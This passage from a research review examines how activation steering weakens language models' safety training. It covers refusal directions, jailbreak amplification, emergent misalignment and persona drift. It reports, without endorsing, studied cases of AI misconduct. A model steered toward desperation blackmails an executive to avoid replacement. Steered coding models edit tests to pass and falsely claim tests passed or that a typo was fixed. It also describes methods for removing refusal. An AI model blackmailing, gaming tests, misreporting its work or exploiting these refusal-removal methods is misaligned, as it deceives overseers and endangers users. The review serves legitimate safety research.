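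It is weaker evidence for the further claim that the damage came from one separable part of the original vector. Removing a direction can also put something in. Take v = (1, 0), which has no component along the second axis, and remove its component along (0.6, −0.8):

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

The corrected vector has a component along the second axis. If that axis stood for refusal, the corrected vector would promote refusal, whereas the original had no effect on it. Something like this probably happened in the two Qwen models, which complied less after the correction than they did with no steering. The search rewarded extra refusals of harmful requests, so it favored such a direction. The claim of a separable part is more convincing for Llama-3.1-8B, which returned almost exactly to its unsteered compliance rate.

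### Steering that passes the usual safety checks

A developer who steers a model will presumably test it on some harmful requests before releasing it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III show how such a test can miss the problem. They studied steering against *over-refusal*, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. To protect genuine refusals, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples used to build the vector for four of the methods. The fifth method removes any overlap between its vector and the direction for genuine refusal.

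On plain harmful requests, the precautions seemed to work. The share of safe replies changed by between −10 and +5 percentage points, and rose in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and method. But when Goyal and Daumé III put jailbreak text in front of the same requests, the share fell in all 20, by 5 to 30 points. Llama-8B gave safe replies to 55% of the jailbreak prompts before steering and to between 25% and 36% afterwards.

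The threshold example shows how this can happen. Most plain harmful requests lie well above the threshold, so a small push towards compliance doesn't change the reply. A jailbreak has already moved the request close to the threshold, so the same push does change the reply.

Steering toward an output format is a cleaner test than steering against over-refusal, which arguably still targets refusal. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered models to write in JSON, a structured data format, using a vector built from ordinary requests with and without a formatting instruction. In Llama-2-7B, the share of replies in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%, while compliance with 400 plain harmful requests rose from 0% to 11.5%, or about 46 requests. Under an automated jailbreak that kept rewriting each request, compliance rose from 77% to almost 89%. Two other automated jailbreaks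 also succeeded more often against the steered model, but the gains were only two and three requests out of 50.

In the same study, Xiong and colleagues found a bigger effect with a vector that made models more willing to answer harmless questions. It raised Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 38.5%. This is less surprising because they built the vector by reversing a refusal vector, so it targets refusal even though all their example requests were harmless.

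They trace both effects to the opening of the reply, where steering changed the model's word choices most. They also plotted the activations on a two-dimensional map and found that the compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful requests into the region of harmless ones, while the JSON vector moved 58.2%. The map is suggestive at best, because the method behind it doesn't preserve distances and the two shares are nearly equal even though the compliance vector weakened refusal more.

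In all these tests, the developer controls the steering and the attacker only writes prompts. An attacker without access to the model's internals can therefore exploit a weakness the developer introduced by accident. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests, including jailbreaks, on the steered model whenever the vector or its strength changes.

### Broad harm from a narrow source

A vector can also come from fine-tuning. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. The standard example is training a model to write insecure code. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether steering can do the same. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and the copy on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference:

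v = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Then they added v to the activations of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned. On two standard sets of harmful requests, the unsteered model gave almost no replies that were both harmful and coherent. The steered model gave such replies in all 16 categories, from malware to financial advice. Overall, it gave them more often than the fine-tuned copy did, and with less stray code. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports had similar effects. Stronger steering produced more harmful replies up to a point, after which the text became incoherent and the measured rate dropped.

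"Misalignment" may be too broad a word for this result. The tests consist of harmful requests, so they mainly show that the model stopped refusing across many subjects, not whether it would also volunteer harmful ideas in an innocent conversation.

The insecure code may not be essential either. Qi and colleagues, whom Xiong and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning on ordinary, useful data can also weaken a model's safety training. A vector from fine-tuning on secure code would show how much of the effect comes from the insecure code and how much from fine-tuning itself. Cao and colleagues' main comparisons, with the original model and the fine-tuned copy, can't separate the two causes.

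The breadth of the effect seems to conflict with the results for autoencoder features, which rarely worked from one request to the next. Cao and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in how researchers build and test their vectors, and that seems right. Averaging over thousands of prompts keeps whatever fine-tuning changed consistently, which could well include a general readiness to comply. A feature for brand identity isn't meant to represent that readiness, so its effect on refusal is largely accidental and varies with the request.

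### Is refusal unusually fragile?

These results may mean that safety training is unusually fragile and breaks while everything else a model has learned holds. They could also mean that a strong enough disturbance damages every trained behaviour, and that refusal only looks special because it is what these researchers measured.

Some evidence suggests that steering does general damage. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a framework for measuring the side effects of steering, found effects well beyond refusal. Social behaviours got worse by as much as 76%, and steering models away from making up facts shifted their political views unpredictably. Steering that strengthens refusal can also do damage. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, it made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on ordinary benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

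General damage does not easily explain the results for traits, however. The vectors v and −v have the same length, so if only the size of the disturbance mattered, both should weaken refusal. Li and colleagues found instead that reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. When they tested two vectors on harmless requests, the one that made the model comply with more harmful requests led to fewer needless refusals, and the one that reduced compliance led to more. The vectors therefore seem to act on something connected with refusal.

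The over-refusal results are also hard to explain by general damage to the model. One method left Llama-8B's MMLU score unchanged, but the share of safe replies under jailbreaks fell by 30 points. Another lowered Qwen-7B's MMLU score by 29 points and badly hurt its fluency, but its share of safe replies fell by only 5 points. The Qwen result may understate the loss of safety, since garbled replies are less likely to count as harmful, but the Llama result doesn't have that problem.

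It is still unclear whether random vectors can also strengthen refusal. The models refused all 100 requests before steering, so the experiment could not have detected stronger refusal, even if half of the vectors had caused it. Running the same vectors on harmless requests would show whether any of them cause extra refusals.

The stable MMLU scores don't settle the question either. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a model acquires largely in pretraining, so it is a poor measure of other behaviours learned in later training. A stable score can also hide many changed answers, because steering may correct some and spoil others. A model that starts by refusing every harmful request has no failures to correct, so nothing offsets its losses. Counting how many individual answers changed would be a fairer comparison.

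Li and colleagues' capability checks also have problems. Gemma 7B scored 22% on MMLU before steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little measurable ability for steering to damage. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, all four Qwen models had exactly the same score with and without steering. That is odd, since steering alters the activations, and it may mean that the steering wasn't active during the test.

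The most useful missing control is a comparison with trained behaviours unrelated to safety, such as keeping to a word limit or answering in the user's language. Researchers would apply the same vectors at the same strength and count how often each behaviour failed. *SteeringSafety* comes closest by measuring many behaviours, but most of them relate to safety or values. If word limits failed about as often as refusals, that would suggest refusal is no more fragile than other behaviours learned after pretraining. Weakened refusal would be just as harmful, but a remedy designed only for refusal would not protect the other behaviours.

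## Does the gap extend beyond refusal to a model's character and conduct?

Steering also changes a model's character and conduct, but there is less evidence for this than for refusal, and much of it shows steering strengthening or weakening a behaviour the model already showed some of the time. Refusal is easier to change in one respect, because a model that stops refusing only has to answer the request as it would any other. Blackmailing someone or cheating on a test takes more specific behaviour, and it isn't obvious that adding a vector to the activations can produce it.

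### Blackmail and cheating under pressure

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports the best-known experiments, on its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and extracted a vector for each word from the activations characteristic of that emotion. The vectors track more than emotional vocabulary. When a user reported taking a painkiller and asked for advice, raising only the stated dose toward a dangerous level moved the activations further along the "afraid" vector.

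In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model blackmail the executive more often, and steering with the "calm" vector made it do so less often.

However, the test used an early snapshot of the model, which blackmailed in 22% of runs without steering. The released version rarely blackmails. Steering therefore shifted a tendency the snapshot already had, which is a weaker result than getting harmful answers from the Llama model that had given none in text. Steering the released version in the same scenarios would better test whether its good behaviour holds.

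The blackmail rate is also an imperfect measure of conduct because it leaves out behavior that is hardly better than blackmail. Moderate steering with "anger" raised the rate, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage and so wasn't blackmail.

Anthropic got similar results for *reward hacking*, which means passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it. In one task, the model had to write a program that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. All the test lists shared a mathematical property, so a program relying on it could pass without being able to add up lists in general. Across such tasks, "desperate" raised the rate of reward hacking and "calm" lowered it.

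Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, and the model's text then contained outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, though in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. A reader could still find the cheating in the code, but couldn't tell from the text that a change in activations had made it more likely.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that these vectors shouldn't be called emotions because they alter Claude's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation, which is what defines emotion in biological systems. Anthropic doesn't claim that the model feels anything, and the effects on blackmail and cheating don't depend on what the vectors are called.

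### Exact rates in open-weight models

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, ran a related experiment on publicly downloadable models. They had each model write short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as reviving a sourdough starter or recovering data from a corrupted backup. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, but nobody cheated in any of them. They used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a vector for a task going badly.

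Qwen3.6-27B then received coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other, with an instruction not to edit the tests. The honest response was to report that the task couldn't be done. On one task, the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs, usually by editing a test. Subtracting the vector at increasing strengths lowered the rate to 83%, 39%, 10% and 0%. On a second task, the model cheated in 41% of runs without steering, and adding the vector raised the rate to 75% and then 87%.

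The 0% is misleading. In 13 of 20 runs at that strength, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after being told it had failed, so it had little reason to cheat. Scores on standard exams showed little sign of this, falling only 5.8 points in mathematics and 3.7 in general knowledge. The 39% is more believable because at that strength the model still pointed out the contradiction and kept submitting honest fixes.

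Comparisons at that same strength suggest that the vector's meaning matters. A random vector didn't change the rate of cheating, while subtracting a vector for desperation lowered it to 64% and subtracting one for nostalgia lowered it to 83%. Nostalgia has no obvious connection to coding, so perhaps subtracting almost any emotion would have produced 14 points of the 58-point drop, but that leaves most of the drop unexplained.

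Other models responded less. Gemma-4-31B cheated in 42% of unsteered runs, 56% with the vector added and 20% with it subtracted. In gpt-oss-20b, subtracting the vector cut the use of a forbidden shortcut from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it caused no increase. The vector also made no difference to Gemma on a business task where copying a competitor's work counted as cheating. The instructions for that task were unclear about whether the model could open the competitor's file. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the vector only affects cheating that the model treats as forbidden, which fits this result but is based on it alone.

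The steering that changed how often the model cheated was also about ten times larger than the rise along the same vector that preceded cheating in unsteered runs. The experiment is good evidence that this vector can affect how often a model cheats, but much weaker evidence that it explains most cheating in normal use.

Altering how a model represents its situation can also affect its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that weakening the model's representation of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, while blackmail, deception and sycophancy stayed near zero.

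### Moving a model away from the assistant character

As well as influencing single acts such as blackmail and cheating, training gives a model the general character of a helpful assistant that introduces itself as an AI. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly that character is fixed in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They first instructed each model to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, for 1,200 replies in all. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies that stayed in character, and did the same for replies that each model gave as itself. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference:

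axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation over the other characters

Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end of this axis, and ghosts and bards lie near the other.

Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to fully adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. Under steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

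A model that claims to be Alex Carter isn't necessarily dangerous, so Lu and colleagues measured harm separately, using 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona willing to help with something harmful. Unsteered, the three models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts. Steering away from the assistant raised the rates only slightly, but they were already high, which left limited room for an increase. Plain harmful requests drew harmful replies only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time, so steering the models in the same way on those requests would be a more informative test.

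A second experiment comes closer to that. The researchers assigned the model a character in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. The position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies at between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring those figures shows that position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The character the model plays also matters, much as the imagined character of the user did for Llama 2. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved the activations about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often.

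Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant's end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of the AI's own nature moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted into the role of a romantic companion and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Nobody had altered Llama's activations, so a developer could find this kind of failure without white-box access, but would need to test long and emotional conversations as well as single requests.

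To prevent such drift, Lu and colleagues introduced *activation capping*, which keeps the component along the axis from falling below a limit τ. Write v for the axis, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)·v

Suppose τ is 2. If an activation's component along v is 5, the minimum of 5 − 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the component is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and raises the component to 2. The model therefore runs normally unless the component falls below τ.

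Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their performance on four capability tests. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the work. Both figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers tried many settings and chose the one that did best on this kind of jailbreak. Even after a 60% reduction, a model that had given harmful replies to 80% of the jailbreaks would give them to 32%.

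Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. Their experiments support this conclusion about identity. For harmful conduct, leaving the assistant character seems to matter less than which character replaces it. A model without the assistant's habits can still take on a harmless character, such as an angel.

### Behaviour that was absent before steering

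In all of these experiments, the models already showed some of the behaviour before steering. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, studied behaviour with a measured rate of zero. They planted it by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three fictitious characters with two traits each. One is an alien who studies quantum computing to conquer humanity. Another explains science like a cheerful rubber duck and urges people to give up their friends. The third likes owls and acacia trees.

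After this training, the model expressed none of the traits when asked neutral questions. The researchers then steered it towards the first trait of each pair and measured how often it expressed the second. They also tried prompting it to show the first trait.

| Trait encouraged | Trait measured | Neither steered nor prompted | Steered, best setting | Prompted, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking owls | Liking acacia trees | 0% | 60% | 56% |
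| Interest in quantum computing | Wanting to conquer humanity | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| Rubber-duck style | Discouraging friendships | 0% | 70% | 45% |

The figures for steering look higher, but the comparison isn't fair. Each one is the best result from a search over many settings, with only ten answers per setting, whereas the prompted figures average three prompts with 100 answers each. Picking the best of many small samples inflates the result. If 20 settings each had a true rate of 50%, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would show 8 or more out of 10 is

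1 − (1 − 56/1024)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

The typical rate could therefore be much lower than 90%. But the increase from zero is real, because a trait that never appears can't reach 6 out of 10 by chance.

The most useful result comes from a control in which Hahm and colleagues steered the same model without the document training. Steering it towards an interest in quantum computing never produced a wish to conquer humanity, at any setting. The same steering brought out that wish in the trained model because the documents had linked the two.

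Overlap between the two vectors doesn't fully explain the link, either. Removing the second trait's direction from the steering vector still left peak rates of 60% to 80%, similar to the result for personality vectors and refusal.

This is a concern for safety testing, since a model can contain a harmful association that ordinary questions don't reveal. But a tester without white-box access would also have found this one if they had happened to ask the model to take an interest in quantum computing. The model also only stated a goal when asked about its goals, and the experiment didn't test whether it would act on that goal.

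### What steering cannot supply

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that steering works much better for some kinds of behaviour than others. They compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, and an automatic judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it displayed the intended behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
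|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting for traits and misaligned behaviour, but did much worse for characters and especially for real people. Bas and Novak argue that this is because steering can change a disposition but can't add knowledge. Applying the same vector at every token can give a reply an extraverted tone throughout, but a reply in the character of Marie Curie needs particular facts at particular moments.

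This is partly right, but the prompt only described who Curie was, and the model supplied the rest of her biography from its weights. Those facts were also available when the model was steered. The steering vector failed to call them up, though a vector built differently might succeed.

The scores also have problems. When Bas and Novak varied the strength of steering, stock characters reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of the order in the table. The ranking may therefore depend partly on the strength used. Steering also made responses less coherent, with an average coherence score of 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting, and less relevant, with a score for staying on topic of 44.0 compared with around 80. Some of the apparent misalignment could be a side effect of this. For example, steering raised the score for hallucination, or making things up, by more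 than 60 points over prompting, but an incoherent model may make things up anyway.

Deception might be another kind of conduct that steering fails to bring out. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with three autoencoder features linked to manipulation and disregard for others. Steering raised the model's average score across 12 short scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher scores mean more antisocial choices. Exploitation, aggression and claiming undeserved credit all increased, but the model still wouldn't hide a defect from someone buying a car or let a colleague take the blame for its mistake. They suggest that deception may rely on a separate mechanism.

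Their own results with prompting support a more modest conclusion. Instructing the model to be manipulative raised the average to 4.83, or 58 points out of 60. The two deception scenarios must therefore have scored at least 8 out of 10 between them, even if they accounted for both missing points. So the model would choose deception when prompted to be manipulative, but these three features didn't bring it out. A separate deception game gave identical answers under every condition, including the manipulative prompt, so it can't show whether steering is at fault. The score did rise from 2.0 to 3.6 in one scenario, which involved letting a misunderstanding continue because it is profitable. The researchers classed this as exploitation, but many people would call it deceptive.

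Berg and Lulla also report that steering raised the rate at which the model endorsed harmful choices from 20% to 48% in moral dilemmas where the harm achieved little. But steering in the opposite direction, which should have made the model kinder, also raised the rate, to 40%. Much of the first increase therefore probably comes from disturbing the model's activations, regardless of direction.

Current evidence suggests that steering can make a model behave in ways that depend on a general disposition, such as giving up on honest attempts sooner, caring less about other people or no longer identifying as an AI. Many of these dispositions seem to come from pretraining. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that emotion vectors shifted activations in the expected direction in all nine models tested, including five that had not been trained as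 assistants.

A constant vector is much worse at producing conduct that depends on specific content, and it can't supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks. But a capable model may already have what it needs. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen towards cheating, the vector contained nothing about how to cheat. The model found and edited the test that was blocking it, then said it had corrected a typo.

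## Why does safety training leave this gap?

Researchers have offered six main explanations. Most of them can be true together, because some concern what the training procedure rewards and others concern how the finished model turns a harmful request into a refusal. The evidence for them varies in strength. If a model stops refusing when researchers change some part of it, refusal depends on that part. Finding only that activations differ between harmful and harmless requests is weaker evidence, because the model may not use that difference.

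### Training scores only text

One explanation is that training evaluates what a model writes. The graders for GPT-5 and Beam scored replies, not activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) lists five standard methods, including imitation of example replies and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and all of them take their signal from generated text. Training therefore checks a model only in the internal states that its training text produces, and does not directly constrain what it does in other states.

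Taken literally, this explains too much, since models usually refuse new harmful requests as well. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of over-refusal, analyses how training on one prompt spreads to others. In simplified form, a small training step on prompt x changes the output on prompt x′ by roughly

change at x′ ≈ step size × K(x′, x) × error at x

where K(x′, x) is large if the model treats the two prompts similarly. Harmful prompts are similar to one another, so learning to refuse some of them teaches the model to refuse many more. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous are similar to them too, which is how over-refusal arises. Earlier in training, the probability of refusal reached about 10% even for ordinary prompts.

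The study measured K only between prompts, but the same reasoning should apply to altered activations. If K is 1 for the training prompt, a steered state with a K of 0.1 gets a tenth of the push towards refusal that the prompt gets. If so, refusal should weaken as steering moves the activations away from any that text produces, and many different disturbances should weaken it. The small effects of random vectors fit that prediction.

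This explanation doesn't account for why removing one particular direction out of thousands works so much better than pushing in a random one, which depends on how models refuse.

### Knowledge that stays in the model

A model can stop giving harmful answers without losing the ability to give them. Safety training might only add a mechanism that blocks these answers, and steering might disable that mechanism. If so, the steered model's answers should be about as good as those it could have given without safety training.

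The steering results are the best evidence that knowledge survives safety training, since a steering vector can't supply the knowledge behind a detailed answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also cite evidence that unwanted capabilities can stay latent after safety training, including a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues on toxicity and preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies. According to *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Jain and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning changes the weights only minimally, in a way that groups the activations for unsafe requests together. A small change is more likely to redirect knowledge than to erase it, although its size alone doesn't prove that.

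Ghandeharioun and colleagues looked for the blocked answers with *early decoding*, which converts the residual stream from an earlier layer into a token and skips the remaining layers. Llama 2 13B answered 39% of the reworded harmful requests with normal decoding and 56% with early decoding. They conclude that harmful information is often still present in the earlier layers when the final text is safe.

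The 56% is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts a request as answered if decoding from any one of 13 layers produced an answer. The best single layer reached only 40%, one request more than normal decoding. With 13 attempts per request, the total would rise to 56% even if each attempt had just a 2.5% chance of turning a refusal into something the judge counted as an answer:

0.39 + 0.61 × (1 − 0.975¹³) ≈ 0.56

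Some of those could be the judge's mistakes, because it agreed poorly with people in this study. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest instead that different layers contain safeguards against different requests, which would also produce a low rate at each layer and a higher total.

Early decoding also replaced only the first token of the reply. The model wrote the rest with all its layers, as usual. So the experiment mainly shows that a different first token can lead to an answer, and it gives little evidence about whether the earlier layers already contained that answer.

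*The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested a similar idea on cultural knowledge. Over successive stages of training, models refused more of the sensitive questions, but the average accuracy score of the answers they did give rose from about 0.48 to 0.66. This is consistent with training blocking knowledge rather than erasing it, as the paper says. But the score leaves out refused questions, so a model that had forgotten some answers and refused exactly those questions would show the same pattern.

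### One refusal direction or several

If training adds a block, its structure should affect how easily steering can remove it. Arditi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the structure is very simple, since ablating a single direction removed most refusals from 13 models. Refusal is concentrated by other measures too. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads (the separate units that make up attention), and work by Chen and colleagues in which 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect.

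Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute the single direction. Instead of averaging activations, they started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusals and ablating it removed them, with little change on harmless requests. They then searched for whole sets of such directions. In every model they tested, they found a *cone*. In two dimensions, with b₁ and b₂ at right angles, a cone consists of all the directions

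r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are at least 0 and not both 0

and directions throughout it control refusal. The cones they found had up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, but larger models seemed to support more of them.

A cone of refusal directions doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still interact. When the researchers ablated a direction at right angles to the usual refusal direction, activations in later layers also contained less of the usual direction. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting this condition, and ablating any one of them still produced far more harmful answers than ablating a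 random vector did. In a small Gemma model, ablating enough of them together produced more harmful answers than ablating the usual direction alone.

This is causal evidence that refusal has more than one part. It may also explain why removing a personality vector's overlap with the refusal direction did so little to restore refusals. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same example replies, which they had generated using the usual refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

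They also used a computer search to test whether text can reach these directions, and found strings of characters that suppressed one of the independent directions. Adding these strings to harmful requests got the model to comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. The search also rewarded strings that made the model begin by agreeing, so suppressing the direction may not fully explain the compliance. Even so, text can apparently reach some of the same weak points as steering, so the gap can't consist entirely of states that text never reaches.

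Joad and colleagues offer a compromise between the two views. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of vague ones and of ones that assume the model has a body. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Adding any of them nevertheless made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, in much the same proportions whichever direction was used. The wording of the refusals did differ. The direction for requests that assume a body, for example, made the model stress that it isn't human. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions share a common core that determines whether the model refuses, and have more specialised parts that influence how it refuses.

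At the reported strengths, most directions made the model refuse almost everything, and any two vectors that do that will look alike. The ablation results are more informative. When ablated, a direction computed from all 11 kinds together turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers, depending on the model, while most directions computed from a single kind turned less than 25%. This supports a shared core but also suggests that a narrow set of examples captures it poorly.

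*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which studies models that can use software tools, reports results that conflict more sharply with earlier work. Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals of plain harmful requests in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama models, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma models. Arditi and colleagues had removed refusal from other Qwen and Gemma models. Differences in model version or in how the researchers computed the direction could explain the conflict. However, in all five models, a smaller component along the direction predicted that the model would take an unsafe action. The study therefore calls the direction a partial mediator, meaning that it accounts for only some of the behaviour.

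Steering may also act on something that comes before the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found a "compliant persona" direction that suppresses refusal even though its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Even a small overlap can matter if the vector is long, as with the trait vectors, so the study's conclusion that direct cancellation can't be the reason is too strong. But an effect through later layers is plausible, and would resemble what Wollschläger and colleagues saw with directions at right angles.

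### Why refusal becomes so concentrated

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, August 2026) proposes that the geometry arises because refusals in training data are too alike. Many of them start with the same token, such as the "I" in "I'm sorry".

The mathematics is fairly simple at the last layer. A model has one vector w for each token in its vocabulary, and a token becomes more likely as the final activation moves towards its vector. Suppose training tries to make token r the first token of the reply. The gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) is

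g = −w_r + (average of all the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities)

Training reduces the loss, so it moves the activation against g, towards w_r and away from the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the data starts with "I", every harmful example moves the activation towards the same vector.

Labunets measures this concentration by *stable rank*, which is 1 when all the changes lie along a single line and grows as they spread over more directions. For the first tokens themselves, it has a simple formula:

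stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 16 if refusals have 16 equally common openings. The rank of the activation changes inside the model may differ, because later calculations can compress or spread those changes, but it should also rise with the variety of openings.

To test this, Labunets trained separate copies of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with each copy's refusals beginning in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways. Training continued until each copy refused at least 60% of the time, so that the copies would start the comparison with similar refusal rates. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the activations, and ablating a single direction then removed fewer refusals.

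Labunets changed the training data and kept the questions fixed, so this is better evidence than a correlation between models would be. But it comes from one model with about a billion weights, refusing chemistry questions. Labunets also didn't test ablating several directions at once. If varied openings only spread refusal over four directions, Wollschläger and colleagues' results suggest that removing all four might work. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

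### The first tokens of the reply

Repeated openings matter more if the opening determines whether the model complies. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* credits Qi and colleagues (2025) with defining *shallow alignment*, in which safety training protects only the first few tokens, so getting past them defeats it.

This gap could easily arise in a model that writes one token at a time. Once a reply has agreed to a request and given the first line of a list, the most natural continuation is the rest of the list, a pattern the model learns from ordinary text. If its safety training contains only replies that refuse from the start, the model has few examples of stopping halfway.

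Forced openings provide the most direct evidence, since they change only the start of the reply. In the comparison of seven models, a forced opening alone made the ordinary Llama-3-8B answer most of the requests it normally refused. Early decoding supports the same explanation if it is treated as a change to the first token. Xiong and colleagues propose that steering towards an output format weakens refusal in the same way, because a reply that must start as structured data is less likely to start with an apology.

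This explanation is incomplete. If it were complete, steering the first few tokens would be nearly as effective as steering the whole reply, and a model that withstood forced openings would also withstand steering. The second prediction has already failed, because the version of Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training refused every request after a forced opening but complied with most of them under steering. A likely reason is that steering continues after the opening. After a forced opening, the model can return to refusing at the next token, but a vector added at every token continues to make refusal less likely.

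### Recognising harm without refusing

A refusal requires at least two steps. The model has to represent the request as harmful, and that representation has to make it refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites Zhao and colleagues (2025) for evidence that models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and Joad and colleagues cite a similar finding by Yeo and colleagues (2025). If so, steering could break the connection between the two while leaving the representation of harm intact.

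Much of the support for this comes from *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) tested models with 3 and 7 billion weights before and after training on reasoning that made them less safe. Probes told harmful from harmless requests with 98.1% and 98.3% accuracy before the training, and 98.3% and 98.6% afterwards. So the information about harm survived, even though the models used it less. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) makes the same point about models fine-tuned on harmful examples, that they can lose safe behaviour without losing information about harm.

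Probe results like these are only correlational. The harmful and harmless requests came from two different collections, so a probe could score well by picking up differences in topic or style. Even a perfect probe shows only that a classifier can find the information, not that the information affects whether the model refuses.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested this causally by swapping parts of the activations between runs, though in just one model. The part of the activations that carries broad moral content accounted for about two thirds of the effect on the model's moral judgements. Refusal depended instead on a much narrower signal of harm, which the model passed on through a few tokens just before its reply. A model can therefore represent in detail why something is wrong but base its refusals on a small part of that information, so steering only has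 to disturb that part.

The same study found that one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which reason before answering, could detect harm and still be persuaded not to refuse. That makes the disconnect less likely to be specific to steering.

Some steering seems instead to affect whether the model recognizes a request as harmful. For example, subtracting the "selfish user" vector led Llama 2 to interpret requests more innocently. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking a steered model whether the request it just answered was harmful. If steering broke only the link between recognizing harm and refusing, the model should usually say yes.

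### What the base model already had

A *base model* has been through pretraining but not the later training that turns it into an assistant. If base models already have some mechanism for refusing, safety training may only need to strengthen it.

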